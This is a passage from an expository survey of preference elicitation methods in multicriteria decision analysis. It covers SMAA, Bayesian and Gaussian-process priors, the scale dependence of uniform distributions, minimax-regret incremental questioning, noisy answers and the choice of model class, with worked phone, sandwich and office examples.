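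Sampling error is easy to control. With 10,000 independent draws, an estimated share of 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. But even a share of 100% doesn't prove that a preference is necessary, since the draws may have missed a small region where the order reverses. Linear programming is still the right way to test whether a preference is necessary.

### Shares of compatible capacities

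Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2018), in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*, apply SMAA to interacting criteria. They sample 2-additive capacities that fit the decision maker's statements and compute every alternative's Choquet integral under each capacity.

One of their invented examples has 18 alternatives, each scored from 0 to 20 on four criteria. The decision maker says that criterion 1 is more important than criterion 2 and criterion 3 more important than criterion 4, and describes how three pairs of criteria interact. Across two million sampled capacities, alternative 11, with scores of 16, 7, 14 and 10, ranks first most often, in 26% of the samples, and beats each of the other alternatives in at least 63% of them.

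The decision maker then makes three comparisons, none involving alternative 11 or alternative 15 (which scores 20, 7, 4 and 12). Alternative 15 now comes first in 36% of samples and alternative 11 in 30%, but alternative 11 still beats alternative 15 in 54% of samples. An analyst would therefore recommend alternative 15 if counting first places but alternative 11 if counting head-to-head wins.

The average capacities can help in choosing what to ask next. The average term for criteria 1 and 3 together is 0.08 among capacities that put alternative 11 first and −0.20 among those that put alternative 15 first. Someone who sees these two criteria as largely redundant will tend to favour alternative 15, which does very well on criterion 1 and badly on criterion 3.

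Reporting a separate share for each conclusion can also hide how rarely the conclusions all hold together. Pelissari and Duarte (2020), in *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis*, sort five students into accepted, waitlisted and rejected, sampling uncertain marks and class limits along with the capacities. Each student's most common class occurs in 54% to 100% of samples, but all five of these assignments occur together in only 18%. They therefore also report shares for whole combinations of assignments.

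Sampling the capacities isn't enough if the analyst fixes something else that the stated preferences leave open. In another example, Angilella and colleagues compare ten cars by price, acceleration, top speed and fuel consumption. These criteria have no common scale, so the researchers sample scales as well as capacities. The Seat Ibiza comes first in 72% of samples and the Skoda Fabia in 28%. When they keep only the scale that separates the stated preferences most clearly, the Ibiza's share rises to 97% and the Fabia's falls to zero.

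The imaginary decision maker accepts that scale, but few real buyers could say whether a price of €15,700 should score 0.71. The printed scales also score slower acceleration higher, which looks like a mistake and favours both of these cars.

### Priors and noisy answers

SMAA normally treats the stated preferences as correct. A Bayesian analyst can allow for mistakes by combining a prior, which gives a probability to each utility function before any answers, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of the answers under each function:

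$$p(U \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(\text{answers} \mid U)\; p(U)$$

If the likelihood is 1 for functions that reproduce every answer and 0 for all others, the posterior is the prior restricted to the compatible set. With a uniform prior, this is the distribution SMAA samples from.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses a prior that doesn't fix the shape of the utility function. A Gaussian process treats the utilities of any list of alternatives as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how similar the alternatives are. In the tutorial's example, an invented person, Alice, compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees. With the tutorial's settings, the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a correlation of 0.80, those two degrees apart 0.41, and those five degrees apart almost none. The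 prior therefore favors smooth curves but allows several peaks.

After Alice makes 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model gives roughly even odds that she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it gives a probability close to 1, although she still has not compared the two directly. Any of that confidence that doesn't follow from transitivity comes from the assumption of smoothness.

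For answers that may be wrong, Benavoli and Azzimonti use

$$P(\text{she says } x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(x) - U(y)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. Recall the woman whose true values for $a_1$ to $a_4$ were 3, 1, 5 and 6, but who misspoke and said she preferred $\{a_2\}$ to $\{a_1\}$. That answer removes her true function from the compatible set. With σ = 2, the noisy model gives such a slip a probability of 16%, so her true function becomes less likely but stays in consideration.

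*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this a main argument for Bayesian methods. It uses additive functions and a similar formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring x to y is $e^{U(x)}/(e^{U(x)} + e^{U(y)})$. In one test, a measure of how well the model recovered the true preferences fell only from 0.936 to 0.882 as the share of biased answers rose from zero to 20%.

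They say the method cannot exclude the person's true model, but this holds only if that model is additive. Their formula also assumes so much noise that each answer counts as weak evidence. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so even when someone compares the best conceivable alternative with the worst, the formula gives her a 27% chance of choosing the worst.

Noise in a person's answers can help show how strong their preferences are. Suppose the phone buyer answers the same questions many times, choosing $a_4$ over $a_3$ in 99% of cases but $a_2$ over $a_1$ in only 60%. Under the normal model, the difference in utility between $a_4$ and $a_3$ is then about nine times the difference between $a_2$ and $a_1$. That puts $\{a_1, a_4\}$ above $\{a_2, a_3\}$, which no number of consistent answers about single features could establish. But the inference assumes that only the difference in utility affects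 her error rate. She might waver between $a_1$ and $a_2$ because she doesn't know what either feature does.

Recent papers use further evidence of this kind. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) adds how long people take to answer and where they direct their attention. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) combines Bayesian inference with deck-of-cards judgements like those of the cooperative's president.

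### Uniform over what?

Most of these methods start from a uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues justify theirs by saying they have no reason to favour one model over another before they see any answers. The phone example shows why this is not enough to justify a uniform distribution.

Write $u_1$ to $u_4$ for the values of the four features, and define the spacings between successive values:

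$$s_1 = u_1, \quad s_2 = u_2 - u_1, \quad s_3 = u_3 - u_2, \quad s_4 = u_4 - u_3$$

The phone $\{a_1, a_4\}$ beats $\{a_2, a_3\}$ exactly when $s_4 > s_2$.

First suppose that the values add up to 1. The spacing $s_1$ is part of all four values, $s_2$ is part of three, $s_3$ of two and $s_4$ of one, so

$$4s_1 + 3s_2 + 2s_3 + s_4 = 1$$

The four terms, $t_1$ to $t_4$, are non-negative and add up to 1. Since the change of variables is linear, a uniform distribution over the utilities is also uniform over these terms. The fraction $t_2/(t_2 + t_4)$ is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The condition $s_4 > s_2$ is equivalent to $t_4 > t_2/3$, which holds when this fraction is below 3/4, so $\{a_1, a_4\}$ wins with probability 3/4.

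Now suppose instead that the best feature is worth 1. Then

$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 = 1$$

A uniform distribution over the utilities is now uniform over the spacings. It is symmetric in $s_2$ and $s_4$, so the probability that $s_4$ is larger than $s_2$ is 1/2.

The two scales describe the same preferences, since dividing all four values by $u_4$ turns any function on the first scale into one on the second without changing any ranking. The probabilities differ only because of the distributions, as equal volumes on one scale are not equal on the other. The ratio of the weight on functions near the one where only $a_4$ has value to the weight on functions near the one where all four features are equally valuable is 256 times as large under the first distribution as under the second.

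The same method gives probabilities for the other open pairs.

| Comparison | Values add up to 1 | Best feature worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_2\}$ | 93% | 75% |
| $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_3\}$ | 80% | 50% |
| $\{a_1, a_4\}$ beats $\{a_2, a_3\}$ | 75% | 50% |
| $\{a_3\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_2\}$ | 67% | 50% |
| $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_2, a_3\}$ | 60% | 25% |
| $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ | 50% | 17% |

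Changing the scale reverses the majority for $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$. Her answers and the model's assumptions settle 110 pairs, which have a probability of 0% or 100% on both scales. The choice of distribution therefore matters for exactly those pairs where a single function would give an unsupported prediction. An analyst who reports "75%" without naming the distribution makes a milder form of the same mistake.

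*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) treats relative volumes as probabilities only under an assumed uniform distribution. The volumes depend on the scale even if they are read only as a count of how many functions support a conclusion. The centroid and measures of regret also depend on the scale.

Other modelling choices have similar effects. Wang and colleagues divide each attribute's curve into segments and put a uniform prior on the rises in value across all of them. If commuting time has four segments and having a gym has one, the prior gives commuting four times the expected weight of the gym. An analyst who adds breakpoints to make a curve more flexible therefore also makes that attribute more important, before the decision maker has said anything. Gaussian processes aren't neutral either, because cubing every utility leaves the decision maker's preferences unchanged,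 but the cubes of normally distributed utilities are not normally distributed.

Wang and colleagues point out that the answers outweigh the prior as comparisons accumulate, but this happens only if the answers bear on the open question. If the phone buyer keeps giving the same ranking of single features and the analyst treats it as certain, the two probabilities stay at 3/4 and 1/2.

Uniform weights also produced overconfident estimates in Wójcik and colleagues' large sorting experiment, where the most common assignments were correct less often than their shares implied.

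### Better grounds for the weights

An analyst who knows something about the decision maker can use an informed prior. *Pseudo-criteria versus linear utility function in stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis* lets partial preference information enter SMAA as a distribution over weights.

Data about other people would give the probabilities a clearer meaning. Suppose an estate agent has records of 100 earlier clients who gave the same answers as the present one, and 80 of them later chose the larger office. The 80% is a proportion of people, not of volume, so it doesn't depend on how anyone scales the utilities. It could still be wrong for an unusual client, and few analysts have such records.

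Without such data, the analyst can try several distributions and report the range of results. In the phone example, the probability that $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_2\}$ is 75% under one distribution and 93% under the other, so both favour $\{a_4\}$. For $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_2, a_3\}$, the probabilities are 25% and 60%. The two distributions favour different phones, so the analyst shouldn't recommend either phone on that basis.

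But the range depends on which distributions the analyst tries. If the analyst allows every distribution, each open pair can have any probability from 0 to 1, and the range adds nothing to the necessary and possible relations. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2019), in *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, report those relations alongside SMAA's probabilities. This is good practice because it shows which conclusions depend on the distribution.

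The decision maker can also supply some of the weighting. She may be unable to rank $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ with confidence, but be 80% sure that the value of $a_4$ exceeds that of $a_3$ by more than the value of $a_2$ exceeds that of $a_1$. The analyst can adjust each distribution so that the functions for which this holds have 80% of the weight. This changes the results for other pairs too. The probability that $\{a_4\}$ beats $\{a_2, a_3\}$ becomes 64% when the values add up to 1 and 40% when the best feature is worth 1. The two figures are closer than before, but which phone is more likely to be better still depends on the scaling.

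## Asking more questions and limiting regret

An analyst who has no reliable weights for the compatible functions can still work out how much the decision maker could lose from a wrong recommendation, and can keep asking questions until that possible loss is small. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that a good decision seldom requires knowing the whole utility function. The decision maker's preferences among unavailable alternatives don't matter, nor do her exact preferences among those her answers already rule out. If a shop has only the phones $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and $\{a_2, a_3\}$ left, nine of the ten open pairs have no bearing on what she should buy. Even finding the best available alternative may take more questions than the improvement is worth to her.

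### Regret over the compatible set

Regret in this method is not a feeling. It is the utility that the decision maker loses if she takes the recommended alternative when another would have suited her better. With $\mathcal{C}$ as the compatible set, the analyst computes three quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
R(x,y) &= \max_{U \in \mathcal{C}} \,[U(y) - U(x)] && \text{(pairwise regret of choosing } x \text{ instead of } y)\\
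MR(x) &= \max_{y} R(x,y) && \text{(maximum regret of } x)\\
MMR &= \min_{x} MR(x) && \text{(minimax regret)}
\end{aligned}$$

The rule recommends an alternative with the smallest maximum regret. This limits the loss even if an opponent chose the decision maker's utility function from the compatible set after seeing the recommendation.

Pairwise regret R(x, y) equals D(y, x), the largest difference in utility used earlier to test a single pair, so the same linear program computes it. A list of 30 alternatives has 870 ordered pairs, so it needs at most 870 such programs. If the maximum regret of x is zero, x is necessarily at least as good as everything else on the list.

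Some choices involve too many alternatives to list. Boutilier and colleagues study car rentals described by 26 attributes, which allow almost 62 billion configurations. Their program finds the configuration with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rivals and utility functions. It then searches for the rival and function that give this configuration the most regret, adds them to the list, and repeats both steps until the search finds no pair that gives more regret than those already listed. The car-rental problem needed only 63 additions and took 15 seconds.

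In the phone example, the rule's recommendation depends on how the values are scaled. As noted earlier, when the four values are at least 0 and add up to 1, the utility of $\{a_1, a_4\}$ minus that of $\{a_2, a_3\}$ lies between −1/3 and 1. The buyer can lose at most 1/3 by choosing $\{a_1, a_4\}$ but as much as 1 by choosing $\{a_2, a_3\}$, so the rule recommends $\{a_1, a_4\}$. If the values are instead scaled so that the best feature is worth 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the rule favors neither set. For $\{a_4\}$ against $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$, the same change of scale reverses the recommendation.

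| Choice | Maximum regrets, values add up to 1 | Maximum regrets, best feature worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a_1, a_4\}$ or $\{a_2, a_3\}$ | 1/3 and 1: take $\{a_1, a_4\}$ | 1 and 1: either |
| $\{a_4\}$ or $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ | 1/2 and 1: take $\{a_4\}$ | 2 and 1: take $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ |

The two scales describe the same preferences, but they compare losses across functions differently. A function that values only $a_4$ is (0, 0, 0, 1) on both scales, so the loss from wrongly choosing $\{a_2, a_3\}$ is 1 on both. A function that values $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$ equally and $a_1$ not at all is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on the first scale and (0, 1, 1, 1) on the second, so the loss from wrongly choosing $\{a_1, a_4\}$ is 1/3 on the first and 1 on the second. Maximum regret compares the loss under one function with the loss under another, and nothing the buyer has said determines which is worse. The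 rule avoids weighting functions by their volume, but it still depends on the scale.

A common unit would help. Boutilier and colleagues ask whether the decision maker prefers an outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Her utilities are then fractions of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, although that difference may matter more under some utility functions than others. They note that money can also serve as the unit. Suppose the phone buyer would pay at most €60 for $a_4$ and at most €40 for $a_3$. The maximum regret is then €40 for $\{a_1, a_4\}$ and €60 for $\{a_2, a_3\}$. She can judge whether €40 is worth worrying about.

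One reason to keep asking questions is that the scale makes no difference once the maximum regret is zero, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change which alternative it ranks first.

### Choosing the next question

In incremental elicitation, the analyst computes the minimax regret and stops if it is below a tolerance chosen beforehand. Otherwise, the analyst asks a question, removes the utility functions that contradict the answer, and computes the regret again. The minimax regret never rises, because removing functions cannot increase any option's maximum regret. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier compared several ways of choosing questions to reduce regret quickly.

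A cautious analyst can choose the question whose less helpful answer leaves the smallest regret:

$$\min_{q} \ \max_{a} \ MMR(\mathcal{C}_{q,a})$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_{q,a}$ is the set of functions that remain after answer $a$ to question $q$. This requires a separate regret calculation for every possible answer to every candidate question. The current-solution strategy of Boutilier and colleagues requires much less computation. The decision maker chooses between the current recommendation, which is the alternative with the smallest maximum regret, and the rival that produces that regret. If she prefers the current recommendation, the regret against that rival disappears. If she prefers the rival, the minimax regret may not fall, but her answer usually removes many functions.

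Four sandwiches from *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) illustrate the strategy. Each has scores out of 10 for flavour and price, with cheaper sandwiches scoring higher on price. Utility is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weight w on flavour.

| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Maximum regret before any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 5 |
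| Duck | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Ham has the smallest maximum regret, and its regret is greatest when compared with duck, so the first question is whether the customer prefers ham or duck. If she says duck, w must be at least 0.7. Duck is then the best sandwich under every remaining weight, and the questioning ends. If she says ham, cheese becomes the recommendation, with a maximum regret of 0.8, and asking whether she prefers cheese or ham settles the choice.

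After she answers "duck", her weight on flavour could still be anything from 0.7 to 1. An analyst who only has to recommend a sandwich can stop there, but one who wanted to predict all her preferences would need to ask many more questions.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated users, asking whether a particular part of the utility function exceeds a given number. In the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at about 18% of the maximum utility, fell below 2% after 80 questions, and was almost zero within 160. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Always asking about the most uncertain part of the function worked much less well, because many such questions concerned combinations of features that no available car or house has. The researchers expected the strategy to work well with comparisons of whole alternatives too, but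 did not test this.

### Questions about a capacity

*Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems* (Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani, 2017) applies the method to the Choquet integral without restricting the capacity to pairs. With ten criteria, the many free weights make each regret calculation slow, but asking a special kind of question speeds it up.

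Each question compares two invented alternatives. One has a perfect score on a group of criteria and zero on the rest, and the other has the same score on every criterion. For example, the dean might choose between a student with full marks in mathematics and statistics but zero in language, and a student with 60% in all three. The first student's Choquet integral is the weight of the group {mathematics, statistics}, and the second's is 0.6. If the dean prefers the first student, the weight of that group, and of every group containing it, is at least 0.6. The analyst sets the uniform score so that either answer would leave the same minimax regret.

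Such answers put simple upper and lower bounds on the weights of groups. To compare two alternatives, the program then needs only the groups that appear in their Choquet integrals. With ten criteria, there are at most 19 of these groups. For 1,000 alternatives and ten criteria, one initial calculation of minimax regret took 276 seconds with the general linear programs and 0.014 seconds with an algorithm designed for these bounds.

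Benabbou and colleagues simulated 100 decision makers with random capacities choosing among 1,000 alternatives on ten criteria. After about 20 questions, minimax regret averaged less than 10% of its starting value, but it was still above 70% when questions of the same kind were chosen at random. The actual loss from taking the recommended alternative fell below 10% of the same starting value after about eight questions. In a smaller test with five criteria and 150 alternatives, the current-solution strategy needed about as many questions as the strategy using the special questions.

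The special questions therefore save computing time but do not reduce the number of answers needed. Their drawback is that they involve unfamiliar cases, since few people have met a student with full marks in two subjects and zero in the third. For small problems, the current-solution strategy seems preferable because its questions are about real alternatives.

The method can also rank and sort alternatives. To produce a ranking, the analyst finds the best alternative, removes it from the list and continues with the answers already collected. In sorting 1,000 alternatives into ten classes, the average loss fell below 10% of the initial regret after five questions, but the largest loss for any single alternative took about 30 questions to fall below 20%.

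### Wrong answers

All these guarantees depend on every answer being correct. Suppose the sandwich customer's true weight on flavour is 0.9, which makes duck worth 9, ham 7 and cheese 5.4. She mistakenly says she prefers ham to duck, then correctly says she prefers ham to cheese. The analyst recommends ham and reports a maximum regret of zero, but the customer's actual regret is 2 points. Her first answer removed her true weight from the compatible set, and no later answer can restore it.

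With the current-solution strategy, either answer to a new question is consistent with the earlier answers, so the contradiction never shows. Benabbou and colleagues consider avoiding redundant questions key to efficiency, and acknowledge that their method checks neither the decision maker's consistency nor the suitability of the Choquet integral. An analyst who wants the questionnaire to detect mistakes has to make it longer than the shortest possible one.

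Adam and Destercke keep functions that contradict an answer but give them less credence. They use possibility theory, which assigns each function a number between 0 and 1 that, unlike a probability, doesn't have to add up to 1 over all functions. An answer given with confidence c leaves functions that agree with it at 1 and lowers the others to 1 − c. One way to combine answers is to multiply these numbers. The analyst then averages the maximum regret over nested sets of functions:

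$$\sum_{i} (\alpha_i - \alpha_{i+1})\, MR(x, \mathcal{C}_{\alpha_i})$$

Here $\alpha_1 = 1 > \alpha_2 > \dots$ are the possibility levels that occur, followed by a final 0, and $\mathcal{C}_{\alpha}$ contains the functions with possibility at least α. When every answer has confidence 1, this is the ordinary maximum regret.

Suppose the analyst gives each of the customer's answers a confidence of 0.7. After she mistakenly says "ham over duck", weights up to 0.7 keep possibility 1 and higher weights drop to 0.3. Cheese has the smallest averaged regret, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.06, and its worst rival is duck. She correctly says that she prefers duck to cheese. Ham now has the smallest averaged regret, but the questioning continues because that regret is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, not zero. Ham's worst rival is duck, so the analyst asks the first question again. If she answers correctly this time,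 the highest possibility of any weight is 0.3, and her true weight is among those that have it. The analyst can tell that something is wrong because the highest possibility is below 1.

Adam and Destercke tested this in 200 simulations with 30 alternatives, four criteria and up to 15 questions. The simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. Questioning stopped as soon as the method detected an inconsistency.

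| Confidence assumed by the analyst | Average actual loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |

Allowing for error more than halved the loss, and the exact confidence mattered little between 0.5 and 0.7. However, progress is slower when all the answers are right. An alarm also doesn't show what went wrong, since it went off both for simulated people who made mistakes and for people who answered by a rule that gave most of the weight to an alternative's lowest score, while the analyst assumed a weighted sum. Adam and Destercke leave repairing such conflicts to later work.

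A simpler approach is to count mistakes. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, sample many sets of weights and count, for each, how many of the user's answers would be mistakes if those weights were hers. They keep the weights with the fewest mistakes, or nearly the fewest, and stop asking questions when all of these agree on the best alternative. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, then false weights that disagree with the true ones on K questions produce K(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes on average. With 10% errors and ten such questions, the expected difference is 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a few wrong answers are unlikely to mislead the analyst. With only one such question, the false weights produce fewer mistakes than the true ones 10% of the time.

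This calculation treats errors as independent. But a customer who thinks a high price score means an expensive sandwich will make the same error every time, so counting will favour the wrong weights.

Other recent papers also aim to tolerate noisy answers. *Noise-Tolerant Active Preference Learning for Multicriteria Choice Problems* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) adapts a general learning method with a theoretical guarantee against noisy answers. The method applies to both linear and non-linear models, and learns a function for both predicting choices among new alternatives and finding a good one on the current list. *A non-Bayesian preference elicitation approach for noisy decision models* (Pourkhajouei, 2025) reports high accuracy with much less computation than Bayesian and minimax-regret methods.

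### What the guarantee costs

Real users, unlike simulated ones, get tired of answering questions. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase, though they consider the number reasonable when the stakes are high. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain wrong answers, which the basic method can't tolerate. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that every answer is right is about 36% after 20 questions and under 2% after 80.

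An analyst can limit the burden on the decision maker by capping the number of questions. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) includes a version of its method that takes as an input the largest number of questions the decision maker can answer. Minimax regret suits such a limit, because at every stage the analyst has a recommendation and a bound on how far it could fall short of the best option. Benabbou and colleagues cite a user study that validated a regret-based system called UTPref, so there is also some evidence from outside simulations.

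Many of the questions only prove that a choice is good after the analyst has already found it. In simulations by Benabbou and colleagues, guaranteeing that a choice was good took about twelve more questions than finding it. Someone choosing lunch would probably skip those extra questions, but a company awarding a large contract might want them. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients asked for guarantees because they didn't want to "leave money on the table".

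The worst case that determines the recommendation may also be implausible. Choosing $\{a_2, a_3\}$ has a regret of 1 only if $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are all worthless, which is an odd view for someone who has ranked them. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few questions usually rule out such extreme cases, and that bounds on utilities are easier to obtain than a credible probability distribution. This is convincing when there is time for the questions. Otherwise, the analyst should at least show the decision maker the utility function that produces the worst case and ask whether it could be hers.

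Adding an alternative that nobody chooses can also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of light and location with unknown weights, and two offices score (1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7). Their maximum regrets are 0.4 and 0.5, so the rule recommends the first. Adding a third office with scores (0, 1) raises the first office's maximum regret to 0.7 and leaves the second's at 0.5, so the rule now recommends the second.

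This makes sense as a limit on her losses, because she could now lose more by taking the first office if she cares only about location. It would be absurd as a description of her preference between the first two offices. An analyst who uses minimax regret should therefore say "you can lose at most this much by choosing this one", not "you prefer this one".

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a guarantee for one list of options doesn't carry over to another. After the customer chose duck over ham, duck had a maximum regret of zero. If the shop adds a beef sandwich with scores of 9 and 5, duck's maximum regret rises to 0.8, and the analyst has to ask again. The paper also objects that minimax regret gives a bound only after the questions have been asked, with no guarantee beforehand of how many will be needed.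 Boutilier and colleagues do prove such a guarantee for the strategy of always halving the largest uncertainty, but it is weak, since with 100 parameters, reducing the bound to a hundredth of its initial value could take over 660 questions.

### Preferences made up during the questions

Incremental elicitation treats answers as reports of a utility function that the decision maker already has. She may instead form her preferences while answering, in which case the order and wording of the questions can affect them. Boutilier and colleagues say they set aside framing and the construction of preferences, and assume that users can answer fairly comfortably.

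Suppose the sandwich customer has no settled view on flavour and price. If the analyst first asks her to choose between ham and duck, she may think about flavour and choose duck, which then has a maximum regret of zero. If the analyst first asks her to choose between ham and cheese, she may think about price and choose cheese. That answer limits w to at most 0.5, so cheese has a maximum regret of zero. Each session ends after one question, but the recommended sandwich depends on which question the analyst asked. Allowing for random errors would not help much, because neither answer is a random error.

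One reply is that helping people form preferences is part of an analyst's job. Someone who has never rented an office may need to compare several before she knows what ten minutes of commuting is worth to her. On this view, the guarantee applies to the preferences she has at the end, if they last. That is a reasonable defence if she has had a chance to reconsider, but a questionnaire that never returns to a topic doesn't give her that chance.

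Repeated questions can reveal a missing preference, and they can also reveal inconsistent answers if the analyst changes their order or the examples. If the customer chooses duck on Monday and cheese on Tuesday, the analyst should withdraw both guarantees and ask her what changed.

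## How rich a model to assume

The analyst has to assume a class of utility functions whether they pick one function, report only the preferences that hold under every compatible function, weight the functions or ask more questions. Reporting only those shared preferences avoids an arbitrary choice within the class, but the conclusions can still depend on the class. For example, a preference may hold under every compatible additive function but fail under a compatible non-additive one, and the analyst can't discover this by looking at additive functions alone.

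Take the phone buyer who ranked four features from $a_4$ down to $a_1$. If features can have negative values, her answers settle 26 of the 120 pairs under the additive model. One of these is $\{a_3, a_4\}$ over $\{a_1, a_4\}$, because $a_4$ cancels and she prefers $\{a_3\}$ to $\{a_1\}$. But suppose $a_1$ is a headphone socket and $a_4$ is a sound chip that works best with wired headphones. She may value the two together more than the sum of their separate values. The analyst can allow for this by adding a term w to the utility of every phone that has both:

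$$U(\{a_1, a_4\}) = u_1 + u_4 + w$$

Now $\{a_3, a_4\}$ beats $\{a_1, a_4\}$ only if $u_3 - u_1$ is greater than $w$. Her answers put no limit on $w$, since she has compared only phones with a single feature. If the values are 1, 2, 3 and 5, $\{a_3, a_4\}$ wins 8 to 6 when $w = 0$ but loses 9 to 8 when $w = 3$.

This one extra term removes eight of the 26 conclusions, namely all those in which just one of the two phones has both $a_1$ and $a_4$. Further terms remove more:

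| Terms in the model | Number of terms | Pairs settled, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 4 | 26 |
| Single features and $\{a_1, a_4\}$ | 5 | 18 |
| Single features and all pairs | 10 | 6 |
| Every combination of features | 15 | 6 |

The buyer gives the same three answers in every row. The last six pairs compare single features, and their order follows from her answers by transitivity alone. In the hiring example, narrowing the class to weighted sums had the opposite effect and settled many more pairs.

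If the class contains the decision maker's own utility function and her answers are correct, then any conclusion shared by all compatible functions is true of her. This guarantee fails if the class leaves her function out, which is more likely when the class is narrow. A wide class is safer but supports fewer predictions.

One more answer can sometimes restore many of the conclusions lost by assuming a wider class. If the buyer says that she prefers $\{a_2, a_4\}$ to $\{a_1, a_4\}$, w must be less than $u_2 - u_1$. This restores four of the eight lost conclusions, including that she prefers $\{a_3, a_4\}$ to $\{a_1, a_4\}$. If she gives the opposite answer, the analyst learns that the additive model is wrong for her.

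### A model with a chosen family of terms

Gilbert and colleagues let the decision maker's answers determine which combinations of attributes get a term. They write the utility of an alternative A as

$$U(A) = \sum_{S \in \theta,\ S \subseteq A} u_S$$

where θ is a family of attribute sets and $u_S$ is a positive or negative number for each set S in the family. An alternative collects the terms for all the sets it contains. If θ contains only single attributes, the model is additive. If θ contains every non-empty set, the model can reproduce any ranking of the alternatives, with or without ties.

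A model with every possible term has 15 terms for four attributes and 255 for eight, but a few terms often suffice. For example, five terms reproduce the whole ranking of the woman who values four attributes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 and subtracts 10 when $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ occur together, whereas a model with every combination of up to three attributes has 14. Gilbert and colleagues checked by computer that every set of terms that fits her complete ranking contains those five. For criteria with many levels, *Robust ordinal regression for value functions handling interacting criteria* similarly adds bonuses and penalties for pairs of criteria to an additive function.

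Gilbert and colleagues prove that new answers can only add to the preferences a family settles, as long as the family still fits the answers. This is also true of robust ordinal regression generally. They also prove that widening the family can only remove settled preferences. If θ contains a smaller family θ′ and both fit the answers, every pair settled under θ is settled the same way under θ′.

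The first claim holds for the same reason as with weighted sums and Choquet integrals, since any function built from the terms in θ′ is also a function in θ, with the additional terms set to zero. The second claim follows from the first. Adding terms can remove a conclusion but cannot reverse it, because if θ settled B over A while θ′ settled A over B, θ′ would have to settle both, which is impossible.

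This holds only when one family contains the other. In their follow-up, Gilbert and colleagues show that separate families can contradict each other after a single answer. Suppose someone has said only that she prefers $\{a_1\}$ to $\{a_2\}$. A family with a term for $a_1$ alone fits her answer if $a_1$ has positive value, which makes $\{a_1, a_2\}$ better than having neither attribute. A family with a term for $a_2$ alone fits if $a_2$ has negative value, which makes $\{a_1, a_2\}$ worse than having neither.

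### Searching for the simplest families

Four attributes allow 32,768 families of attribute sets, and any family that contains a fitting one also fits. Gilbert and colleagues therefore consider only the simplest families that fit. They first minimise the degree, which is the size of the largest attribute set in the family, and then the number of terms.

Their search starts with an empty family and uses a linear program to test whether the answers fit. If they don't, the program's dual identifies answers that contradict one another under the current family. Suppose the woman with the penalty of 10 ranks the single attributes, then says that she prefers $\{a_1\}$ to having no attributes and also to $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$. Under the additive model, each bracket in this sum must be positive:

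$$2(u_1) + 2(u_2 - u_1) + (u_3 - u_2) + (-u_2 - u_3) = 0$$

Positive numbers can't add up to zero, so no additive function fits. A term for $\{a_1, a_2\}$ would remove the contradiction, because $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$ is the only alternative in these answers that contains both attributes. A term for $\{a_1, a_4\}$ wouldn't help, because none of the alternatives contains both. The search tries each helpful addition in turn and abandons a branch once it is more complex than the best family found so far.

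For this woman, the search finds three simplest families. Each has four terms for single attributes and one term for a pair, which is $\{a_1, a_2\}$, $\{a_1, a_3\}$ or $\{a_2, a_3\}$. Her actual family also has five terms, but the search excludes it because its largest set has three attributes. The pair $\{a_2, a_3\}$ is worse than no attributes under the family that has a term for it and better under the other two, so a cautious analyst would make no prediction about it.

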